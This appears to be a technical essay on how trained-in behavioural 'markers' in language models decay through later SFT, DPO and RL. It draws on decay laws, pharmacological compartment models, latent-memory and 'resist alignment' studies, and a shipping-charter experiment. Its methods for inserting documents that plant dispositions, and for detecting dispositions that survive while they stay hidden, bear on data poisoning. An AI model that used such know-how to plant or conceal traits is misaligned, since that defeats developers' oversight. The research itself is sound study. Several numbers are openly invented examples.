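Retention reaches one half when *kt* = ln 2, so

half-life = ln 2 / *k* ≈ 0.693 / *k*

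If *k* is 0.1 per 1,000 examples, the half-life is about 6,900 examples. Retention falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first 6,900 examples and from 0.5 to 0.25 over the next 6,900. If the decay is not exponential, the number of examples it takes to halve retention depends on when the developer starts counting.

The effect of the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in midtraining shrank by a smaller fraction per update as training continued, so its decay was not exponential. On average, the documents kept 68% of their peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Exponentials drawn from the peak to each of these figures, using the middle of each range, have half-lives of about 2,700, 3,700 and 5,800 updates. Part of this slowing probably comes from the learning rate, which fell steadily to zero, so later updates changed the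 weights less.

### Invented facts in pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found a different law in an earlier experiment, reported in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining OLMo models, forerunners of Olmo 3, from checkpoints at three stages. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in the same words, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different wordings, and the last forty appeared once. Pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps without the passages.

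Each passage came with 15 sentences for the model to complete. Five repeated the passage exactly, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine facts from different parts of it. After every step, Chang and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the correct endings. They divided the remaining gain by the peak gain, defined as the highest value in the 50 steps after the last exposure. The peak comes slightly after that exposure because the optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over several updates. This ratio has the same form as retention, but it uses the model's own earlier score instead of a control arm, so it does not correct for general drift.

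The ratio fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) = −*a* log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The decay constant *a* is the steepness of the line. Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their numbers make sense only in base 10. For exact repetition in the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, they estimate that the gain would reach zero when the logarithm of the token count is 11.02. In base 10 that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms it would be about 61,000 tokens, a tiny part of one batch.

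The decay constant in this case was 0.25, so the model lost a quarter of the peak gain with every tenfold increase in training, or about 7.5% of it with every doubling. On the fitted line, half the gain is gone after 250 steps and all of it after 25,000, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the 1,500 steps measured. The line can't hold at very short times, where it rises above 1, or at very long ones, where it falls below 0. It isn't a power law, although Chang and colleagues call it one. A power law would be straight only with both axes logarithmic, and it would never reach zero.

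The same model at the middle checkpoint had these decay constants:

| What the test required | Same text, normal batch | Reworded text, normal batch | Same text, small batch | Reworded text, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reworded sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combining facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With the normal batch size, exact repetition produced a larger initial gain, but that gain faded faster, and the two kinds of passage ended at a similar level. A developer who measured only the peak would therefore overrate repeated documents. Of the three skills, combining facts was the hardest to acquire and usually the slowest to fade. It is also the closest to a disposition.

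Forgetting was faster when Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, but they also restarted the optimiser in those runs, which made the early steps unstable.

### Choosing a clock

How much the small batch sped up forgetting depends on whether time is counted in tokens or steps. With exact repetition, the estimated point of complete loss came about 37 times sooner in tokens but only about 2.3 times sooner in steps, because each step used one-sixteenth as many tokens. A half-life therefore can't be interpreted without its unit.

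Steps, examples and tokens all ignore the learning rate. At the latest checkpoint, where the learning rate was lowest, the decay constant for exact repetition was 0.20 instead of 0.25. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same constant rate, the latest no longer forgot more slowly. A clock that adds up the learning rates of all the updates allows for this. The training settings of Banaei and colleagues show how much it can change the apparent length of a stage:

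| Stage | Updates | Peak learning rate | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 23,852 | 0.000074 | 0.89 |
| SFT | 13,466 | 0.00003 | 0.20 |
| DPO | 2,905 | 0.0000025 | 0.0036 |
| RL, both parts | 10,416 | 0.0000005 | 0.0052 |

RL had about three quarters as many updates as SFT, but the sum of its learning rates over those updates was only about a fortieth of SFT's. A marker might therefore survive RL mainly because the weights barely moved.

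There is a theoretical reason for this clock. AdamW, the usual optimiser, shrinks the weights slightly at every update, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a setting called weight decay. If the setting is *λ* and the learning rates are *η*₁, *η*₂ and so on, the share of an early update that survives this shrinking is

(1 − *λη*₁)(1 − *λη*₂)… ≈ *e*^(−*λ*(*η*₁ + *η*₂ + …))

This is an exponential law in which time is the sum of the learning rates. However, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that models forget faster than the formula predicts. Banaei and colleagues' results show the same pattern. With their weight decay of 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of about 9% over all of midtraining, but the documents they inserted earliest lost at least 79% of their effect. They used no weight decay in SFT, and the average effect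 still fell by 30%. Most of the loss must therefore come from new updates overwriting old ones.

The learning rate still helps determine at what point in training a model retains its data best. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches, in the order the models had seen them. For a given shape of learning-rate schedule, the resulting curves looked alike whenever the product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps was the same. To predict the curves for other schedules, Bergsma and colleagues also had to account for how far training had progressed, because early updates lose value as the rest of the model changes.

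A developer can also measure directly how much the weights move. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the size of every change to the trainable weights and uses the total to decide when a model should review old examples. The method retained earlier tasks better than its competitors, but it also adjusted how strongly each review held the weights in place, so the result does not isolate the benefit of timing reviews by weight change. The total also includes back-and-forth movement, so it can be large even when the weights end up close to where they started.

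For a marker study, the sum of learning rates is a sensible main measure of training time within a stage. The developer should also record the number of updates, examples and tokens, so that others can convert the result to those units.

### Why a half-life belongs to one stage

A half-life measured in one training stage does not carry over to the next, whatever unit of time is used, because the data and the training signal change. SFT on travel advice might directly affect a harbour preference that SFT on arithmetic would leave alone, even at the same learning rates. A marker's effect can also grow from one stage to the next, which a decay law cannot describe. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the effect was 70% of its midtraining value after SFT, 90% after DPO, and 89% after RL.

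The starting checkpoint and the model's size also affect forgetting. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained them on medical abstracts. Later checkpoints learned less of the new material and forgot more of what they already knew. When Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into two OLMo models, the larger one, with 5.9 times as many parameters, took about six times as many steps to forget them to the same extent. A pilot on a small model could therefore make a marker look far more fragile than it would be in a large one.

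A marker's age can also create a false difference between stages. If a marker's retention falls by 0.1 with each doubling of later training, it falls by 0.1 between 1,000 and 2,000 examples but by only 0.014 between 10,000 and 11,000. A late stage can therefore appear to overwrite less than an early one simply because it came later. To compare the two fairly, the developer can run each kind of training on its own copy of the same freshly marked checkpoint.

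### Telling the laws apart

Suppose the harbour marker has a retention of 0.8 after 1,000 SFT examples and 0.7 after 2,000. These figures are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple the learning rate is constant, so examples can serve as the clock. An exponential through the first reading alone has a half-life of

1,000 × ln 2 / −ln 0.8 ≈ 3,100 examples

The two readings together fit a logarithmic law with a loss of 0.1 per doubling:

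*R* = 0.8 − 0.1 × log₂(*t* / 1,000)

Under this law, half the marker remains at 8,000 examples. The readings fit a plateau law equally well. Here retention falls towards 0.6, and the part above 0.6 halves every 1,000 examples:

*R* = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1/2)^(*t* / 1,000)

In that case retention never reaches one half.

| Examples | Exponential | Logarithmic | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
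| 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 questions per arm and a starting difference of 56 points, each retention figure has a standard error of about 0.04. The exponential law predicts retention of 0.64 at 2,000 examples, which is too close to the measured 0.70 to rule that law out. A checkpoint at 4,000 examples would separate it from the logarithmic law, since the exponential predicts 0.41 there and the logarithmic predicts 0.60.

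An exponential is harder to exclude if it can start below 1. If some of the marker disappeared almost immediately, the curve could start at 0.91 and pass through both readings. It would then predict 0.54 at 4,000 examples, still close to 0.60, but 0.31 at 8,000, far from 0.50. The checkpoint at 8,000 is therefore the most useful addition. The developer would need another at 16,000 to distinguish the logarithmic law from the plateau with confidence. A sum of a fast and a slow exponential could match either over a limited range, and the developer would need a model of what the sum's two parts represent to choose between them.

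The law also depends on the scale the developer uses for the score. Suppose a model chooses north 98% of the time and its control 50%. The model's lead is about 4 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing north). If later training halves that lead to 2, the model still chooses north 88% of the time. Retention is 0.5 in log-odds but 0.79 in percentage points. Chang and colleagues measured log-probabilities, so a marker study that counts choices may not find their straight line. A developer who records the probability of each option can check both scales.

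### Half-lives without a law

A developer who doesn't want to assume a decay law can record when retention first falls to half its initial level. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *ForgetBench* to study edited facts. Editing changes a model's weights directly to replace one answer, such as a person's age, with another. They made up to 500 successive edits and retested the earlier ones after every ten. An edit's age is the number of edits made since. They smooth the curve of average accuracy against age, interpolate between points, and define the half-life as the age at which accuracy first falls to half its initial level.

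The half-life of isolated facts ranged from 5 edits to more than 500 across four editing methods and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With one method, AlphaEdit, the half-life was 39, 236 and 452 edits in three of the models and more than 500 in the fourth. For questions about relationships between people and posts on social media, accuracy sometimes rose as more edits followed.

Several of these half-lives are less informative than they look. In one model, a method called WISE had a half-life of 82 edits for isolated facts, but its accuracy on new edits was 2%, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The half-lives of 5 and 6 edits are shorter than the ten-edit windows used for smoothing. In the model where AlphaEdit's half-life exceeded 500 edits, rewording the question lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points, so the edit had lasted only for the original wording. A half-life should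 therefore be reported with the starting accuracy and the accuracy on reworded questions.

The first crossing can also come from a temporary dip. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught 23 types of fact in turn to the language models BERT and GPT-2, repeating the cycle several times. Early on, the pretrained models sometimes seemed to lose one type of fact suddenly, then recovered it after learning an unrelated type. A definition based on the first crossing would record a short half-life for something the model still held. Requiring retention to stay below one half at the next two checkpoints avoids this mistake.

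### Plateaus

A retention curve that levels off may show that later training no longer affects what is left of the marker. It may also reflect the learning rate schedule. When the learning rate falls to zero, every marker stops fading, so retention plotted against training steps levels off. Plotting retention against the learning rate summed over steps removes this effect, because the final steps then take up almost no room on the axis.

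A logarithmic decline can also look flat. Under the invented logarithmic law above, retention falls by less than 0.02 between 8,000 and 9,000 examples, well within the measurement error. Once the curve seems to level off, the developer should at least double the amount of training and check that retention has not changed before claiming a plateau.

Even a long plateau in one experiment is weak evidence of how long a marker will last in another. Sun and colleagues inserted absurd paragraphs that left a trace for 10,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues used far more repetition, showing a 124-million-parameter model some benchmark questions 144 times during pretraining. But after roughly 12 billion further tokens, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen.

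### Where to put the checkpoints

Training software usually saves checkpoints at equal intervals, which is a poor spacing for measuring any of these laws. Banaei and colleagues had a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates, so they missed the true peaks. Dividing by a peak that is too low makes retention look too high.

A better schedule puts one checkpoint immediately after the last marker document and ten more at 25, 50, 100 and so on, doubling up to 12,800 updates, which is close to the length of the SFT stage in that experiment. This gives several readings during the rapid early loss and enough later ones to distinguish a slow decline from a plateau. If the learning rate changes during the stage, the developer can space the checkpoints by the running total of the learning rate instead of the number of updates. The developer should take a reading from both marked arms and any control at each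 checkpoint. Readings from one run share its chance variation, so the developer should fit a curve to each run separately and compare the half-lives across runs.

Measuring only at the end of a stage cannot establish a half-life, because any of the laws can fit a single point. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts a question as forgotten if a model answers it correctly before a stage and incorrectly afterwards. This measures the total loss well, but not its speed. Similarly, the compassion advantage that had vanished after 5,000 examples could have lasted for 4,000 of them or for 40. If only one extra measurement is possible, it should come early in the stage, when the laws that agree at the end differ most.

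## Modelling storage and expression as compartments

A marker that fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards may have two parts that behave differently. Drug levels in the blood often follow the same pattern, which pharmacologists explain with a two-compartment model. The central compartment is the blood and the organs it reaches fastest, and the peripheral compartment is the other tissue. *Nonstandard Finite Difference Method Applied to a Linear Pharmacokinetics Model* gives the usual assumptions that the drug mixes quickly and evenly within each compartment and leaves the body only from the central one. The blood level falls quickly while the drug spreads into the tissue, then slowly as the drug returns to the blood.

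*On Finding and Using Identifiable Parameter Combinations in Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Biology* (Meshkat, Kuo and DiStefano, 2014) analyses a version in which the substance can leave from either compartment. Physiologists have used this version for labelled cholesterol, which they inject into the blood and measure only there. It suits a marker better, because later training could erase a disposition whether or not the model expresses it.

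### The equations for a marker

Let *E* be the part of the marker that the model expresses, and *S* the part that it stores without expressing. The total stored is then *E* + *S*. Time *t* is measured in thousands of later training examples, at a constant learning rate.

d*E*/d*t* = −(*a* + *b*)*E* + *cS*

d*S*/d*t* = *aE* − (*c* + *d*)*S*

Each rate corresponds to something that training might do:

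- *a* is the rate at which the expressed part falls silent. SFT might teach a chat manner in which the preference for northern harbours no longer shows, although the weights still hold it.
- *b* is the rate at which the expressed part disappears altogether because new updates overwrite it.
- *c* is the rate at which the silent part returns to behaviour, for example when training strengthens a linked trait, as it did with owls and acacias.
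- *d* is the rate at which the silent part disappears.

No one has estimated these rates for a marker value, so the following numbers are invented. Let *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.01 per 1,000 examples, starting from *E* = 1 and *S* = 0. Trying solutions of the form *e*^(−*rt*) gives

*r*² − (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)*r* + (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* = 0

or *r*² − 0.46*r* + 0.009 = 0. Its solutions are *r* = 0.440 and *r* = 0.0205, which correspond to half-lives of about 1,600 and 34,000 examples. The full curves are

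*E* = 0.906*e*^(−0.440*t*) + 0.094*e*^(−0.0205*t*)

*S* = 0.716(*e*^(−0.0205*t*) − *e*^(−0.440*t*))

| Later examples | *E* | *S* | *E* + *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

After 5,000 examples, the model's choices show only 19% of the original marker, but the model still stores 75% of it. Expression takes 1,800 examples to halve, and the next three halvings take 2,100, 3,000 and 13,000 more examples.

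Each half-life depends on both compartments. The silent compartment drains at a rate of 0.06, which alone would give a half-life of about 11,600 examples. The slow half-life is longer, at 34,000 examples, because most of what leaves the silent compartment becomes expressed, and three quarters of that later falls silent again.

### Three numbers for four unknown rates

A developer who measures only expression can't work out the four rates. A curve for *E* that starts at 1 gives three numbers: the two rates of decline and the share of the curve that declines fast. The initial slope equals −(*a* + *b*), so *a* + *b* = 0.4. The two rates of decline add up to 0.46, so *c* + *d* = 0.06. The product of the two rates of decline is 0.009, so *ac* = 0.4 × 0.06 − 0.009 = 0.015. Meshkat and colleagues also find that, in their model, measurements of the first compartment determine the total outflow from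 each compartment and the product of the two exchange rates, but none of the four rates separately.

Three very different sets of rates therefore produce exactly the same curve for *E*:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *E* after 5,000 | *S* after 5,000 | *E* + *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0225 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

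The top and bottom rows are the extremes, because no rate can be negative. Pharmacologists often avoid the problem by assuming that nothing leaves the system directly from the peripheral compartment, as in the top row. A developer has no comparable reason to assume that later training leaves intact whatever the model isn't expressing.

Measuring only the second compartment doesn't solve the problem either. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* examines a drug that leaves the body only from the central compartment, while the experimenter samples only the peripheral one. Swapping the values of the elimination rate and the rate of return to the central compartment then leaves the data unchanged.

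Measuring both expression and total storage determines all four rates. The total, *E* + *S*, starts at 1 with a slope of −*b*. In the example, that gives *b* = 0.1, so *a* = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, *c* = 0.015/0.3 = 0.05 and *d* = 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01. The developer could measure the total using the probability that the model assigns to a statement that the fictional shipping assistant books northern harbours. They would calculate its retention from the difference in log-probability between the north and south arms. This works only if losing a tenth of the score means the same on this test as on the expression test.

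The calculation also assumes that *S* starts at zero. *A simple method for identifying parameter correlations* stresses that starting conditions affect which rates an experiment can determine. A drug infused over many hours has time to fill the tissue, so its level in the blood falls more slowly afterwards than after a single injection. Similarly, if the developer inserts the marker documents over a long stretch of training, some of the marker may already be silent by the end. With *S* = 1 at the start, *E* would take 2,200 examples to halve instead of 1,800.

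Even a solvable model needs precise data. *Parameter identifiability of linear-compartmental mammillary models* distinguishes structural identifiability, which assumes noiseless data, from practical identifiability, which allows for noise. With 1,000 questions per arm, retention in the harbour study had a standard error of about 0.04, so the developer could not distinguish the retention of 0.06 at 20,000 examples from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 16,000 questions per arm, and variation between training runs would remain.

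### A gate in front of intact storage

In a rival model, the marker stays in the weights unchanged and later training only controls access to it. Let *M* be the amount stored, which stays at 1, and *g* the opening of a gate, between 0 and 1. Then

*E* = *gM* = *g*

If the gate closes along the right curve, the gate model can reproduce any decline in *E*, including the one in the example. The two models differ in total storage, which after 5,000 examples is 0.75 in the compartment model and still 1 in the gate model.

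In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose something like a gate between storage and expression. They argue that a drop in performance after new training often reflects a loss of "task alignment", roughly the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task, rather than a loss of knowledge. In their experiments, the first steps of training on a new task could disrupt this alignment. Keeping the model's bottom layers fixed led to substantial improvements in four settings.

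A language model can retain information that it no longer expresses. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating one sentence, the model later failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In those cases, the sentence's log-probability still retained a median of 69% of its original gain. The model gave the newest fact instead in 68.8% of its answers.

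This result fits the compartment model poorly, because a large silent part should keep feeding expression unless *c* is close to zero. A gate, where the newest fact blocks access to the older ones, fits better, but the stored part had also shrunk by almost a third. The evidence is also indirect. O'Neill and colleagues point out that they tracked one sentence per fact and did not show that the model could recover the facts.

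In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found both a gate and erosion. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies. The answers in set A, such as hometowns and employers, came from one half of a list, and those in set B came from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered although set A never reappeared, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both sets declined slowly without first collapsing.

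Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to what the facts have in common. All the biographies use the same sentence templates, so each update on a new fact moves the model's internal representations of the old facts in the same direction, towards B's half of the answers. The network also rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large common shift obscures the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the details of the new facts, the shift obscures those too, so training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

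They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. Recall of the old facts recovered during training on invented people with randomly assigned details, but not during training on real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never removes it. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

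Post-training is probably like the products, because a shared assistant manner stays useful throughout. A marker could therefore stay hidden until training ends and still be mostly intact. The experiments also suggest a combined model, *E* = *gM*, in which the gate *g* can reopen and *M* slowly erodes. All the old facts in set A shared a gate, so a developer who inserts several markers in one run should check whether they dip and recover together.

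### Memorised text that comes back

In the conference paper *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) report that models can seem to forget a text and later reproduce it without being trained on it again. They tracked hard-to-compress sequences that appeared only once in the pretraining of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

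After the initial checkpoint, the sequences moved towards and away from exact recall about equally often. Their average showed no clear trend, and their spread did not grow as it would in a random walk. Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 needed fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

To test whether the weights had held these sequences all along, Duan and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights at step 10,000. They did this 200 times and kept the best continuation for each sequence. The noise recovered sequences that later reappeared by themselves, but not ones that stayed forgotten or that the model had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not reliably recover the sequences that later reappeared. Even without noise, the model gave these hidden sequences a higher probability than the others, so they could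 still be detected.

A gate whose opening fluctuates explains these results better than a steady drain from expression does. The results don't contradict the rapid forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured in the first 1,500 steps after exposure, because the Pythia checkpoints were 3,000 steps apart, too far to show it. New exposure to similar text could also explain the results. Duan and colleagues removed sequences that shared 30 or more tokens with other training text, but one of their examples is an automated reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, which probably recurs in slightly different wording. The finding also applies to only a small minority of sequences, because the model didn't memorise the rest.

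One low reading of a marker doesn't prove that training erased it. The developer can add noise to the weights of the north and south arms and see whether the difference between them returns. The control arm needs the same treatment, because choosing the best of 200 noisy models would produce an apparent preference by chance.

### A small second dose

The compartment and gate models predict different results when the developer gives a small dose of the marker again. The compartment model is linear, so it follows the pharmacological law of superposition. *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* (Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this law with an imaginary drug that has a half-life of four hours. The first injection raises the concentration to 20 milligrams per litre of blood, and 5 remain after eight hours. A second injection of the same size then adds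 20 to those 5, just as the first added 20 to zero.

Suppose a small dose raises expression in an unmarked model by *x*. If the developer gives it to the marked model at time *T*, expression after a further time *u* is

*E*(*T* + *u*) + *xE*(*u*)

where *E* is the original curve. With *x* = 0.1 and *T* = 5,000 examples, expression rises from 0.19 to 0.29. After another 5,000 examples it is 0.11, compared with 0.09 in a copy that did not receive the dose. What the model still stores has no effect on the gain.

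In the gate model, the dose has nothing to add to storage that is already intact, so it can only open the gate. If it reopens a fraction *r* of the closed part, expression gains *r*(1 − *g*). This gain grows as the marker fades from view, because more of the gate is closed. With *r* = 0.25 and the same decline in expression, the predicted gains are:

| Second dose given after | Gain in compartment model | Gain in gate model |
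|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 examples | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Either model could explain a single gain of 0.10, so the developer should repeat the test on copies of several checkpoints. If several markers share a gate, a small dose of the dye marker might also bring back the harbour preference, which the compartment model does not predict.

A larger gain does not prove there is a gate, because superposition fails when responses aren't proportional to the dose. In the invented pilot study, 0.3 million tokens raised an unmarked model's score by 2 points. On the same curve, that dose would raise a model already at 10 points by about 4, without any hidden storage. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model newly trained on just enough marker documents to match the faded model's score. If the faded model gains more from the second dose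 than the newly trained model does, it probably retains something that its choices don't show.

Research on human movement provides another warning. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, had 14 people reach for targets while a robot arm pushed their hands sideways. Once the participants had learned to compensate, the researchers briefly reversed the push until the compensation disappeared. They then held sideways errors near zero, and the original compensation returned within 10 to 20 trials before fading again. They proposed that a slow process had kept the original compensation, while a fast process had learned to compensate for the reversed push and so cancelled out the original.

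This model predicts faster relearning even though it has no gate, because the slow process is still partly trained. Similarly, in the compartment model, if opposing training pushed *E* to zero after 5,000 examples, the silent part would raise it back to about 0.06 over the next 7,000. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the score of a copy that receives the same further training without the second dose.

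Motor learning researchers still disagree about which account is right. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* argues that linear models with fixed rates cannot explain faster relearning after a long period without the disturbance, which favours a protected store. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* reproduces both faster relearning and spontaneous recovery by having the learner infer which situation it is in, and this inference acts much like a gate. But *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* reports that the slow component takes well over 100 trials to disappear, even though behaviour looks normal after 20 to 40. Most of the earlier studies it examined stopped too soon to rule out leftover learning.

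### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different account, in which a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They treat the model as a compressor of its training data and ask what happens to a large dataset and a small one when training adds a third. Under their assumptions, the change in how well the model fits each dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

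*F* ∝ |*D*| × Δ

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in the distance between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, new training should disturb the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Marker documents are a tiny share of all training data, so on this account they should be among the first things the model loses.

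To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Performance fell quickly and then levelled off. Models trained on more positive examples performed better at first but worse by the end. Performance fell faster early on and more slowly later in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

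The crossing curves are a problem for the compartment model because, by superposition, a marker inserted with a larger dose should stay stronger than one inserted with a smaller dose if both go through the same later training. The curves also fit the spring formula poorly, since a larger alignment dataset should act like a stiffer spring and change less. Ji and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the model's greater distance from its pretraining distribution.

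The theory describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, so it barely covers the order of training. Because the later data in the experiment directly opposed the trained behaviour, the experiment does not show that a marker would revert at the same speed during training on unrelated data, which is the usual case in a marker study.

### Where the analogy breaks

The most basic difference from pharmacology is that a marker has no conserved quantity. A drug molecule that leaves the blood must enter the tissue or leave the body, so a pharmacologist can account for the whole dose. Training, however, can reduce a marker's expression without adding anything to silent storage, and the same weights may support both the model's choices and its recall. The developer therefore has to test the assumption that the term *aE* subtracted in one equation should be added in the other.

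Markers can also grow. In the compartment model, the total can only fall without a new dose:

d(*E* + *S*)/d*t* = −*bE* − *dS*

But the charter model's lead tripled during later training. Palit and colleagues also saw recall of old facts rise slightly at the start of fine-tuning on new ones, apparently because documents that state facts made the model more likely to give factual answers. Silent storage could explain expression returning to its original level, but not rising above it.

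The rates depend on the content of the later data as well as the amount. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating a single sentence, accuracy on the first fact fell to 8–9%. When they used varied examples, it was 44–48%. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. However, repeating one sentence also changed the weights more, which may account for part of the gap. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the examples furthest from the aligned model's predictions contribute most to reversion. Two SFT datasets of equal size could therefore need different values of all four rates.

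Finally, the rates, like half-lives, are specific to one training stage. SFT, DPO and RL would each need four rates, twelve in total, and each stage would start with whatever silent storage the previous one had left. Rates measured on a freshly marked checkpoint may not hold when the same stage runs after another one.

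## What later supervised and preference training does to a marker

Two SFT datasets of the same size can affect a marker very differently, so a developer needs to know which features of the later data matter. The trading charter study by Baines and colleagues gives the clearest evidence, because it includes a control arm and changes one feature at a time.

### Two motives in an invented shipping world

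An AI clerk in this world receives a list of trading runs and the crews that have bid for them, and assigns a crew to each run. Under the charter, every choice follows from rules that don't mention money. A crew qualifies if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has made fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. Among the qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry number. The rival motive, called Coin, is to pick the crew with the lowest total quote, which earns the most profit.

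Baines and colleagues midtrained one copy of each model on documents about clerks who apply the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy on ordinary text only. For the main result, they used 47.5 million tokens of charter documents, repeated four times for a total of 190 million. They then gave all the copies instruction training on about 100 million tokens of general conversations, followed by 8,192 examples of the assignment task. In the ambiguous version of this last stage, both motives always led to the same choice of crew. The tests used cases where the two motives led to different choices.

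### What 164 conflicting examples did

In the largest model (110 billion parameters), replacing 164 of the ambiguous examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut the charter rate from 90% to 13%, while the model's statements about the charter barely changed. The reverse replacement cut the rate at which the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

The number of conflicting examples, 164, is a safer figure to quote than the number of tokens, which the paper gives as 45,000 in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. Examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them would contain roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model learned only from the assistant's replies, which made up about 2% of each example, so only a few thousand tokens carried the conflict.

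Comparing 164 examples with 190 million tokens also makes the marker look weaker than it was. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they favored neither. Only the 164 distinguished the motives, and all of them opposed the marker. They had a large effect even on the control.

The full results include a control for each main comparison. Each pair of percentages in the table below shows how often the marked model and its control chose the crew that the inserted motive favours.

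| Model and marker dose | Inserted motive | After ambiguous examples | Lead | After 2% conflicting examples | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | Charter | 65%, 22% | 43 points | 9%, 8% | 1 point |
| 27 billion parameters, 190 million tokens | Charter | 75%, 43% | 32 points | 5%, 10% | −5 points |
| 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens | Charter | 90%, 37% | 53 points | 13%, 5% | 8 points |
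| 12 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | Profit | 81%, 69% | 12 points | 26%, 28% | −2 points |
| 27 billion parameters, 190 million tokens | Profit | 84%, 47% | 37 points | 17%, 11% | 6 points |
| 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens | Profit | 92%, 55% | 37 points | 46%, 9% | 37 points |

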